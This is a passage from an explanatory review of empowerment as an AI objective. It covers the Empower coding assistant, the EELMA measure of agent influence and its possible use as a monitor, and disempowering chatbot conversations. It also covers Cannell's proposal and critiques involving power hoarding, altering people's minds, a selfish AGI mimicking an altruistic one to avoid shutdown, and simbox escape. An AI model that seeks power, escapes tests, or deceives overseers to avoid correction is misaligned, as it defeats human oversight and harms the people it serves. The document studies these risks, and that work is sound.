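so the number of bits by which the skills can be told apart is a lower bound on the agent's empowerment at s. A second policy learns to move towards states where the bound is high. In Crafter, a simplified relative of the game Minecraft, such agents made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

Ji and colleagues studied agents that increase their own empowerment, and the method does not transfer directly to helping someone else. An artificial agent can discover its skills by trying thousands of behaviours in simulation, but an assistant cannot ask a person to do that. Even after scaling up, the designer still had to decide which outcomes count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the items an agent carried. If they had included health and hunger, an agent would have gained empowerment by learning how to make itself ill.

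## Language models trained to leave decisions to the user

Coding assistants often write too much code. A programmer types the start of a function, accepts a large block of suggested code, and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues treat this as a question of where the assistant should stop. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to fill in what almost any programmer would write next and leave the rest to the user. It applies effective empowerment to text, whereas earlier assistants maximised it in simulated grids and kitchens.

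### Choosing where to stop

The setting resembles GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. At each turn, the assistant suggests some text, and the user accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. After accepting or rejecting a suggestion, the user types some text of their own.

Empower needs no users during training. It starts from programs that already exist and cuts each one at a random point. The assistant will see the text before the cut, and the text after it is what the writer went on to type. Ellis and colleagues assume that the writer would have accepted a suggestion identical to their own next words, so the assistant should learn to produce those words. What remains is to decide how many of them. An untrained copy of the assistant estimates how likely the writer's continuation was, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Empower keeps the longest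 continuation for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

The left side is the surprise of the passage in bits, and η is a threshold that the designer chooses. The passage must have a probability above about 80% at η = 0.32, and above 1 in 16 at η = 4. Ellis and colleagues then fine-tune the assistant (train it further) to produce the kept passage given the text before the cut. The copy that estimates the probabilities is not given the description of the programming problem, so a passage counts as predictable only if it is predictable from the code so far.

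In principle the method can learn from any text that people have written, but the experiments used text from other language models. For the main tests, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote one solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and Ellis and colleagues kept them whether or not they worked.

Suppose a program in the training data contains the line `def clean_up(records):` and is cut just after that line. The table shows what the writer wrote next, with invented probabilities. It treats each line as a unit, although Empower works with tokens.

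| Next line | Probability of the line | Probability of the passage so far | Surprise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count = 0` | 90% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| `for record in records:` | 98% | 88% | 0.18 bits |
| `if record.age > 365:` | 30% | 26% | 1.92 bits |
| `delete(record)` | 85% | 22% | 2.15 bits |

With η at 0.32, the kept passage ends after the second line. Most functions of this kind go through the records one at a time, but the next step could be to look for old records, duplicates or missing addresses. The assistant learns to write two lines and let the user decide what to clean up. With η at 4, the kept passage includes all four lines, so the assistant learns to make that decision itself.

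### What follows from the formula

Effective empowerment here is the information between the user's next token x and the later text:

I(x; later text | text so far) = H(x | text so far) − H(x | text so far, later text).

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so effective empowerment never exceeds the entropy of the next token. If everybody would type the same thing, the user gains almost no influence by typing it. This follows exactly from the formula and is the reason for letting the assistant write predictable text.

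Ellis and colleagues model coding as a process in which the program only grows. Any later text therefore contains the token that the user typed, so the subtracted term is zero and effective empowerment equals entropy. The measure then no longer separates influence from mere variety. Choosing a variable name scores as highly as choosing between two algorithms if both choices are equally hard to predict.

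Empower approximates the rest by using a language model's probabilities in place of the user's and one continuation in place of the average over all possible ones. Suppose that after the test for old records, 85% of writers delete the record and 15% archive it. The entropy at that point is 0.61 bits, but Empower uses only the surprise of what one writer typed, which is 0.23 bits for deleting and 2.74 bits for archiving. The assistant therefore learns to continue past this point from a program that deletes the record, and to stop there from one that archives it. Surprise also adds up across tokens, so ten tokens that are each 97% likely total 0.44 bits, which exceeds the stricter threshold even though none of them involves a real decision.

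Empower never measures how much influence the user has at the point where the assistant stops. The user plausibly has more important things to decide there, but the training does not check this. An assistant that learns by trial and error to raise a user's effective empowerment may create needless decisions, as in the example of the medicine dispenser with a button. Empower has the advantage of not rewarding this, because it only trains the assistant to imitate existing text.

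### When a likely line matters most

Suppose the user has typed the line that tests whether a record is old. The next line, `delete(record)`, has a surprise of 0.23 bits, below even the stricter threshold, so the assistant learns to suggest it. If the law requires the company to keep those records, `delete(record)` is the most consequential line in the program.

A better approximation would not remove the problem, because entropy depends on how uncertain a choice is and not on what is at stake. The exact entropy is 0.61 bits both for the choice between deleting and archiving the record and for a choice with the same odds between two ways of printing the count. A lower threshold would make the assistant stop before the deletion, but also before many harmless lines. To stop only where it matters, the assistant would need to estimate how bad a mistake would be, which depends on what people value.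 The assistant serves users with unusual aims worst, because the suggestion that suits most people is wrong for the 15% who would have archived the record.

In an editor, the user can reject the line. Ellis and colleagues also propose assistants that infer when a person would predictably take an action and take it automatically. Such an assistant would delete the records without asking. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that even a final veto may offer little protection, because deciding whether to use what an AI has made does not give someone control over what the AI does.

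### Simulated programmers and real ones

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models simulating the user. The simulated programmer worked on 554 competition problems and could write ten tokens per turn for up to 50 turns. The baselines were the untrained assistant, the same assistant with its suggestions cut to a fixed length, and assistants fine-tuned on passages of fixed or random length. The table compares the share of problems solved with Empower and with whichever baseline did best.

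| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, though its lead in the fifth was about one standard error. Acceptance rates predicted success poorly. The Llama programmer accepted 54% to 60% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% to 49% of Empower's, but solved more problems with Empower.

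In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the model that played the programmer had also written the training solutions, so the assistant was trained on the output of the same model it later helped. The tables include no results for the programmer working alone, so they do not show that any of the assistants was better than none. The 2025 preprint claimed an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only the most favourable single comparison in its tables comes close to that figure, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version omits it.

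In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for up to 15 minutes. The assistants came in random order, and participants didn't know which was which. One was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
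|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more, and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance.

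Participants therefore preferred an assistant that interrupted them less often and more briefly. The empowerment rule may not explain this preference, because the other assistant had no fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned assistant that simply wrote short suggestions might have done as well. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues also used the looser threshold of 4, which lets a passage run through three successive fifty-fifty choices. They did not report whether participants solved the problems, and the questionnaire had no questions about control.

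Leaving decisions to the user may also slow the work, an effect the study was not designed to measure. In *From Assistants to Agents* (2026), an experiment with 24 developers, a version of Copilot that carries out tasks itself cut the average completion time by 61.7% compared with one that mainly answers questions, though the code was not significantly more correct. Some users would gladly let a model make more decisions to save that much time.

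### How much a language model's own actions matter

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same information measure to the AI instead of the user. The paper uses it to assess language models that act on their own, for example by operating websites. The goal was to measure general ability without relying on people to write hundreds of test tasks.

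Their program, EELMA, works from recordings of what a model saw, what it did and what it saw later. It uses the contrastive learning of Myers and colleagues, with the model's own action in place of the person's. The estimate is the average of

φ(o, a) · ψ(o⁺) − φ(o) · ψ(o⁺),

where φ and ψ are the learned networks, o is the text the model saw, a is its action, and o⁺ is what it saw some steps later.

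Text makes this harder because many sentences can describe one state. A program that counts outcomes treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different places. EELMA first uses a language model to convert each text into a short list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. With reworded descriptions, its typical error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting.

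In these games, models with higher empowerment estimates tended to reach more of their goals. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle.

The results were less consistent in WebArena, a test suite with working copies of websites. The four models tested there were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, the estimates closely followed the models' scores, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all sites, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures of how much a model's behaviour varied did worse, with correlations no higher than 0.16.

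Some of the high estimates came from models failing at their tasks. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test site in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. Its actions took it to many different pages, which raised its score without advancing the task. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, where every model failed nearly all its tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the largest because they invented invalid commands, each of which reliably produced its own error message.

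### A warning sign and a goal

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect a model gaining access. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so the model had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Averaged by run, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score also indicates the size of the estimation error.

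Nobody had programmed EELMA to treat passwords as important, which suggests that a monitor could detect some important steps without a list of forbidden ones. But this was an easy case, because logging in was part of the assigned job and Song and colleagues' printed instructions for their web agents include the address of the password page. The experiment shows that EELMA's estimate rises with access, but it does not show that the estimate distinguishes authorised access from a break-in.

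The quantity I(a; s⁺ | s) measures how much later events depend on an action a, which can be the AI's or the user's. It can therefore serve as a warning about an AI or as a goal on behalf of a user. If the AI's value is high, the people responsible for it may want to look more closely, whereas a high value for the user is what Ellis and colleagues want. Both values can rise together. When a shop owner asks an assistant to log in and change prices, the assistant gains influence, and the owner's next instruction also has more effect. If the assistant then stops following the owner's instructions, its influence stays high while the owner's drops, a change that someone watching only the assistant's score would miss.

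A low score also doesn't guarantee safety. An assistant that deleted all customer accounts every time it reached the administration page would score zero there because its action never varies, like that of the person who always takes the left door. Channel capacity would register the danger. Song and colleagues also note that their measure leaves out an agent's influence over other people's beliefs and decisions. An assistant that mainly talks may have most of its influence this way.

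### Control in real conversations

Researchers have started looking for that kind of influence in records of actual use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated about 245,000 conversations on a five-point scale, from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of them, the person led and the AI assisted. In 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, most often when producing documents. Nearly every type of task included conversations from across the whole scale, so the type of task does not determine how much control people keep. However, the ratings describe who directed the work, not whether the person took their opinions from the conversation.

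Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for that sort of dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations the assistant endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it gave firm moral verdicts on people who were not present, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Such conversations became more common over time. The study could identify only potential disempowerment, because a transcript cannot show what happened to the person afterwards. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) says the cumulative effects of long use in real settings are still unclear.

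These patterns need not reduce the number of things a user can do, since someone who sends a message that the assistant wrote can still send any other. Empower offers little protection, because an apology to a partner may be as predictable as the start of a loop in code, and the method would then teach an assistant to write it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which uses language models to simulate users and grade the replies, suggests that an assistant's support for users' control varies across the six behaviours it tests. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on avoiding manipulation of the user's values.

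Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This weakens the most favourable result for Empower, which is that 14 participants preferred its assistant. Those participants may well have had more control over their programs, but users' preferences don't reliably measure their control.

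## The proposal that advanced AI should empower others

A coding assistant or a simulated kitchen hand has little power of its own, but Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a similar objective for systems more capable than any person. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argued that a safe AI could do without a detailed model of people's values if it gave them the means to pursue whatever they value. He posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, where readers raised objections that apply to most measures of this kind.

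### An argument from shared means

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different final goals tend to want similar means. Somebody who wants to write symphonies and somebody who wants to cure a disease can both use health, money, knowledge and time. He then lists four statements and says that at least one must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
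2. Seeking approximate empowerment is not useful to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability or better across most tasks.
3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. He finds convergence intuitively obvious, and adds that if it were false, that would be good news of another kind. If convergence holds, some approximation of the shared plan should be useful. An AGI that plans in a world full of people has to predict them as well as itself. On his account, a selfish AGI imagines possible futures, locates itself in each one, and estimates how much it could do there. An altruistic AGI does the same for somebody else, so a technical flaw that ruled out the altruistic design would probably rule out the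 selfish one too.

One reader replied that all four statements could be false, and that seems right. An AGI might seek power and understand people well, but altruism might still require something other than empowering them. The argument also needs the premise that more empowerment is good for the person who has it. Cannell defends this premise by appealing to convergence again, so the argument depends mostly on that appeal.

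The fourth statement also assumes that designers can direct an AGI's concern at other people. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, doubted that anyone knew how. In his example, a person feels bad when they learn that somebody else is helpless. They can get rid of the feeling by helping, but also by avoiding the thought or by no longer seeing the other person as someone who matters. Cannell answered that a selfish AGI faces the same difficulty, since it too must find the right agent in its learned model of the world.

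### What convergence requires

Let V(w) be the value that a person places on the state of the world w, and let β be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much less each later period counts. The person's best plan maximises Σ βᵗ V(w at time t). Cannell claims that there is a power function P such that, for a wide class of values V,

best plan for Σ βᵗ P(w at time t) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(w at time t), as β → 1.

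If β is 0.9 per year and there is no final date, the first ten years carry 65% of the total weight. That share falls to about 10% when β is 0.99 and to only 1% when it is 0.999. Somebody who cares mostly about the distant future should spend the near future preparing for it, and those preparations are much the same whatever the person's goals are.

Cannell refers to theorems behind this claim but does not prove it. He quotes a weaker conclusion from Franzmeyer and colleagues, that gaining options is a useful subgoal for a large proportion of rational agents. Those agents could still have very different plans. The theorem of Myers and colleagues also does not show that any two plans coincide.

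A simple example shows what is true in the claim. Suppose a person has $100 that grows by 10% a year and can spend it on a single celebration. With β at 0.9, waiting a year multiplies the celebration's value by 0.99, so the person should spend the money now. With β at 0.95, waiting multiplies it by 1.045, so a person who expects to live 30 more years should save until the end and then spend about $1,745. An AI that maximised the person's wealth would also advise saving until then, whatever the money was for, but it would still advise against spending it in the last year.

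### Power that nobody may spend

Charlie Steiner objected in a comment on Cannell's essay that an AI that only wants a person to be powerful would oppose their using that power, because using it may reduce it. He also compared changing values to water running downhill, with some streams ending in a nearby pond and many rivers reaching the ocean. The desire for power is like the ocean in this comparison, because people, sadists and machines devoted to making paperclips would all end up wanting power, and none would keep their original goal.

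Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, distinguishes what people ultimately want (T), such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power they would gather to get it (P). An AI that maximises P agrees with people while they gather power but disagrees when they exchange it for T. If it always wants them to be powerful later, it will never favour that exchange.

Cannell accepts much of this, hence the "almost" in his title. He says empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, and he would have the AI learn the short-term part directly from people, which he expects to be the easier task. He also thinks many apparent expenses convert one kind of power into another. A submarine trip costs money, but it gives the traveller knowledge and a story that helps win friends. His example of a real conflict between short-term values and empowerment is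 an expensive meal eaten alone.

Cannell's most interesting answer is to give the goal a date. An AI that aimed to maximise human empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to care how people spent their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a fixed goal of this kind would avoid the problem he had described. But someone has to pick the year, and until then any power people spend on a celebration still counts as a loss. Cannell suggests a continuous schedule instead, with a learned discount rate and learned short-term values. A designer who could learn those reliably would already have much of the theory of human values that empowerment was supposed to replace. Byrnes suspects that once the other ingredients were good enough, the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful.

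Stephen Zhao, who had considered doing research on human empowerment and decided against it partly for this reason, gave examples of people who choose to restrict themselves, such as environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree and tourists who shut themselves in a submarine. He also cited the copilot of Du and colleagues, which hovered when it should have landed. Cannell replied that the game was too short for convergence, and that with limited fuel and years of life after the landing, an AI that looked far enough ahead would land. This addresses the hovering, since a crash destroys more options than landing does, but not the case of the protesters, who give up their freedom of movement on purpose. Zhao concluded that human empowerment is not safe to maximise, because a short cutoff makes the AI short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard.

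### Changing what the person wants

An AI can increase a person's power by giving them resources or by altering the person. Byrnes describes an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to the person on Tuesday, which he considers good. Another AI spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, and from Tuesday on the person gathers more resources without help. Byrnes could not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases.

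Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would produce wealth faster by itself than by turning people into better earners. That may be true for a while, but the AI could do both. After it had made somebody rich, a desire to give money away would still reduce their power, and removing that desire would increase it further. Cannell concedes that an AI might eventually want to alter people's minds, once those minds had become the main limit on their power, but he expects such changes to be in their long-term interest.

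His confidence rests partly on a theory of how human values arose. He argues that evolution could not equip animals to plan for descendants decades ahead, so it gave them drives that approximate empowerment, such as curiosity, status and fun, with sex as the main exception. If most values come from empowerment, maximising it should preserve most of them. Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a drive that approximates empowerment will differ from it in some cases, and a strong enough optimiser will find them. He imagines a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. An AI could install it and delete the feelings of trust and friendship, leaving everyone more powerful. Byrnes would still count that as a loss, because people want friendship for itself, regardless of why the desire evolved.

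Cannell's remaining protection is that the AI cannot change a person beyond recognition, because it has to find the same person later to compute their future empowerment. Steiner pointed out that this works only as a constraint. The AI would look for the most powerful being that still passes its test for being the same person, and it could change anything the test doesn't check.

### Influence the person knows nothing about

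In a discussion of an earlier essay by Cannell, Byrnes imagined an AGI that draws up 10,000 possible futures for the universe and chooses one by counting how often he blinks in the next hour. If he could produce any of the 10,000 counts, his empowerment would be 13.3 bits. In the scenario, nobody has told him that his blinks determine the future, so he blinks without trying to choose one. Byrnes added that he would not want the responsibility even if he knew.

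Cannell made two replies. The first was that, as he recalled, the measure discounts random decisions. This is wrong for channel capacity, because choosing between two working doors by coin toss attains the full capacity. His second reply is better. Empowerment counts everything a person could do from a situation, so the AI should prefer a future that leaves many options open, and one strange lottery might leave the person with few. But the AI could hold a new lottery every hour, and the formula contains no penalty for keeping the lotteries secret.

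Another reader suggested a device that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Encryption loses no information, so the person would have as much influence as anyone could, but no way to steer it. The shuffled keyboard of Reddy and colleagues poses the same problem on a smaller scale, except that their user could learn the keys by looking at the screen. The device decides everything at once, so the person would have no chance to learn what their actions do.

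Cannell's essay contains a better remedy than his replies. He notes that some short string of characters, typed into a computer today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Plain channel capacity counts that money as yours because you can physically type the string. He suggests counting only the actions that an agent could feasibly work out. Neither the string nor the secret blinks would then add to the empowerment of someone who could not work them out. The remedy requires the AI to model what each person knows and can figure out.

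### A fence on the stairs

Another of Cannell's critics listed restrictions that most people support even though each removes an option, including fences that stop people falling down stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets with no exposed wires. Cannell answered that each protects more options than it removes, because death, disability and addiction are so disempowering. The critic replied that a perfectly rational person would not fall or become addicted, so an AI would see the fence as useful only if it modeled human irrationality, and that building such a model is most of the original problem.

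Cannell responded that the AI should compute the child's empowerment with its own, better model of the world rather than the child's. A child may not understand what the fence is for and see it only as blocking the way. In the AI's model, the child might fall without the fence, so the AI would put it up without needing a theory of why children misjudge stairs.

This is sensible for a child, but over the long horizon that convergence requires, the same reasoning justifies much more protection. Suppose a child has 3 bits of empowerment in each year of life, the fence lowers that to 2 bits for two years, and a fatal fall lowers it to zero for good. The fence removes 2 bits in total. With 70 years ahead, a fatal fall removes 210 bits, so the fence is worth having if the risk of one is above about 1%. For someone who might live 10,000 years, which Cannell hopes will become possible, the fence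 is worth having at a risk above 1 in 15,000. An AI could justify fences around adults in the same way if it understood the world much better than any adult does.

A commenter named JenniferRM asked what would happen if, after 500 years of a full life, she no longer consented to be in the world. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising only her empowerment would never want her to give up. He thinks this counts in the proposal's favour, because most suicidal people would accept relief from their suffering if they could get it, and because an ideally aligned AI would also prevent suicide. Another reader noted that several countries allow euthanasia, so people do not agree that an AI should always prevent such a death. More broadly, JenniferRM wanted the AI to offer help and wait for consent, acting "never without my permission". That rule would allow the child's fence only if somebody could consent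 on the child's behalf, but it would stop the AI from treating every adult as a child.

Cannell's remedies for the password and the fence conflict. The AI has to use the person's knowledge for the password, or it will credit them with influence they cannot use, but it has to use its own knowledge for the fence, or it will leave the stairs open. One could combine the remedies by using the AI's model to predict what each action would do and a model of the person to determine which actions they could knowingly choose. But the second model would describe the limits of human reasoning, which Cannell told his critic there was no need to model.

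### Other people, and where the agent ends

Byrnes warned that an AI devoted to one person's power might kill anyone who could stop that person and steal money the person did not want. Cannell's answer is to empower many people together, but he leaves open how to combine their empowerment. He suggests that it might be enough to treat humanity as one coordinated agent. However, that agent's empowerment, like the joint empowerment of van der Heiden and colleagues, would not depend on which people held the options.

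Even one person's aims may call for less power. The reader who proposed the encrypting device said that someone might want other people to have power, know that power corrupts, or want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. Cannell later listed people's partial altruism among the gaps in his argument, along with their discounting of the future and the problem of combining different people's aims.

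An AI also has to decide what counts as the agent. One of Cannell's critics observed that an AI could model people as bodies made of atoms, as collections of competing drives, or as "humans-plus-clothes-and-cell-phones". This choice changes how much empowerment the AI measures. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, and software on their phone can send any of 1,024 messages without the person's input. The person alone has 1 bit of empowerment. The person and phone together can produce 2,048 combinations, or 11 bits. An AI that counted both as the agent could increase measured empowerment by upgrading the phone, although the person would gain nothing.

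Cannell replied that a brain-like AI would learn to recognise other agents much as people do. His critic partly agreed, and came to think that different minds are more likely to share the idea of empowering an agent than the details of human values. Byrnes was less sure that even people have a firm idea of empowerment. He asked himself how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and had no answer. Cannell holds that designers would write the measure into the AI's objective, so the AI would not have to learn the everyday concept. The designers would still need to list the turtle's possible actions and the outcomes that count as different.

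In the extreme case, which Cannell himself raises, an AI whose notion of humanity is too loose could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs. He concludes that any successful design needs a conservative definition of whom to empower. The information measure does not supply that definition, so it cannot by itself distinguish empowering others from empowering oneself.

### A preference for variety

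In November 2023, another LessWrong author replied to Cannell with what they called an open-ended alternative. They worried that an AI maximising empowerment would forbid people to live in ways that seemed wasteful, such as withdrawing to the mountains. They proposed that an AI should instead increase the diversity of states in the universe over its whole history, with empowering others as a lower priority. Two states add more diversity the less alike they are, so a cat and a chair add more than a cat and a dog. Ecosystems and cultures take time to produce states that nothing else could, so the AI should be careful not to destroy or hurry them.

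Aiming for variety has an advantage over aiming for empowerment. Suppose ten people can each live in a town or in the mountains. Each has 1 bit of empowerment, whichever they choose. If an AI talked all ten into living in the town, without closing the road to the mountains, their empowerment would stay the same. But the variety in where they live, measured as entropy, would fall to zero. Variety would also fall if the AI wiped out a species that nobody uses or made everyone equally devoted to power. And since nobody can be sure which unusual life will lead to something new, an AI that aimed for variety would have a reason to tolerate choices it considered poor.

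But a more varied outcome is not necessarily one that people would choose. If nine of the ten prefer the town, free choice produces an entropy of 0.47 bits. An AI that assigned five to each place at random would produce 1 bit and leave at least four people where they did not want to be. Similarly, a hospital ward with fifty different diseases is more varied than one with fifty healthy people. The proposal calls for options as well as variety, and would judge each action by whether it gives more options to the greatest number of beings. This brings back the problems of counting options and combining them across people. The proposal also gives no formula for how different two states are. Supplying one would mean deciding which differences matter, which would be hard to do without drawing on human values.

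### An idealised agent that seeks power

If Cannell is right about convergence, almost any AI with long-term goals will seek power to achieve them. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi make the stronger claim that an idealised reward-seeking agent also has a drive towards its own empowerment built into the way it learns.

Their starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, updates the probability of each as it gains experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Hayashi and Takahashi use a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces some of the search with predictions of its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies:

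ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, a is the next action, and ω(π | h) is the weight on policy π, which rises when the policy predicts the agent's own actions well. The objective of Self-AIXI differs from that of AIXI by a penalty,

λ · D(π* ‖ ζ),

where π* is the optimal policy, λ is a constant, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Hayashi and Takahashi identify this term with variational empowerment, an approximation to the mutual information between actions and their results, and conclude that the agent ends up maximising its empowerment. They infer that an AI driven only by scientific curiosity, with no external reward, might still try to acquire more laboratory equipment and computing power.

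We can test the derivation on the hall with two working doors. Suppose the reward is always in the left-hand room, so the optimal policy is always to go left. At first the agent expects to use each door equally often, and the divergence between π* and ζ is 1 bit. After learning, the agent always goes left and the divergence is zero. The hall's capacity is 1 bit throughout, so learning has not increased what the agent could do. The mutual information between the agent's actual choices and the rooms has fallen from 1 bit to zero, so learning has maximised neither the capacity nor the mutual information.

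The penalty can also be read as the error in an estimate of mutual information. Programs often estimate mutual information using a lower bound that contains a guess at which action led to a given result, and a divergence measures how far the bound falls short. When that divergence is zero, the estimate is exact, but the mutual information may still be small. The limit that Hayashi and Takahashi derive creates a further difficulty for them. If the penalty disappears, it cannot explain why a fully trained agent would seek power. The agent would still pursue reward, as AIXI does, but power would have to be useful for that. The familiar argument from instrumental convergence therefore still applies, but the equations do not establish a separate drive for power.

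### Whether behaviour would show the difference

Cannell calls convergence bad news in one respect, because he thinks it would make an altruistic AGI very hard to tell from a selfish one by what they say or do. The altruistic AGI would also gather power at first so that it could do more for people later, so its early plans would closely resemble those of the selfish one.

Suppose an AI's resources double every year, and an altruistic AI plans to hand everything over in year ten. A selfish AI behaves identically until then. In year three, its overseers ask for one unit of resources. That unit would grow to 128 by year ten, so the altruistic AI has a reason to refuse for the sake of the people it serves. The selfish AI has a reason to agree if it expects to be shut down otherwise, so the overseers could easily trust the selfish AI instead of the altruistic one.

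Cannell suggests examining the AI's internal workings and testing it in "simboxes", isolated simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated. A simulated society could run long enough for the plans to diverge. Byrnes strongly supports building such tests but would treat them as an extra layer of protection. Cannell would leave even the idea of a computer out of the simulated world to keep the AI from escaping. Byrnes worries that an AI might change its behaviour after learning about computers in the real world. Cannell compares the change to the difference between people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000, which he considers mild.

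Guckelsberger and colleagues could tell their companion from their enemy within a few moves of a dungeon game because the two characters looked only a couple of steps ahead. With such a short horizon, an AI's behaviour shows whose options it is protecting, but those options may have little to do with what the person wants. Cannell needs a long horizon so that the AI can set aside differences between people's goals, but then its behaviour no longer shows whether it is serving them or itself.

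## An assistant that helps one person and disempowers a bystander

Cannell left open how an AI should combine the empowerment of many people. Researchers who trained assistants in simulation had mostly avoided the question, because their simulations contained one person to help and either nobody else or only opponents. Real assistants will rarely work in such settings. A hospital robot that helps a nurse, for example, shares the corridors with patients and other staff. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to the simulation and found that an assistant trained to widen one person's options often narrowed the bystander's.

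Yang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2025. The second version, from 2026, has a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang, and a new title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It also changes how the simulated people behave, adds randomly generated layouts and compares the assistant with a different baseline.

### The user, the bystander and the assistant

Disempower-Grid is a collection of small worlds made of square cells, with walls and movable boxes. The assistant serves one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, moves around the same grid. Each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, and in some grids they must first pick up a key. In the four example grids, both want to reach the same star and can stand on it together, so neither gains from the other's failure. The two people cannot move the boxes or walk through each other.

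The assistant does not see anybody's goal. Yang and colleagues gave it four different sets of abilities:

- It has a body, and can push or pull a box next to it.
- It has a body, and can push boxes but not pull them.
- It has no body, and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring empty cell.
- It has no body, can move any box, and can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

An assistant with a body can also get in people's way.

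Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance measure, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice and entropic choice. None of these includes the bystander's options. The program calculates all four measures by simulating a user who moves at random. The second version's estimate of empowerment fixes the user's first action, lets everyone move randomly after that, and measures how much knowing the first action helps predict where the user ends up.

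Yang and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on capacity, so their study tests potential influence. They mistakenly call it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but a user with fixed habits can have less effective empowerment than the estimate.

In the first version, a bystander counts as disempowered if the user's empowerment rises during the assistant's training while the bystander's falls. Yang and colleagues compare the average over the first five rounds of training with the average over the last five. Since a new assistant acts more or less at random, this shows whether learning to help the user made things worse for the other person. The second version compares the trained assistant's policy, π_A, with a reference policy, π_ref:

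bystander's loss = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A),

where J_B is the bystander's empowerment over time. A proof in the appendix attributes part of this loss to "local tradeoff" actions, each of which lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least a fixed amount.

### How one push can trap somebody

In the first example grid, the bystander starts with more empowerment and earns more reward than the user, who is stuck in a corner. The trained assistant pushes a box to the right, which lets the user out but blocks the hallway the bystander needs. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could also pull the box back afterwards, but it never does.

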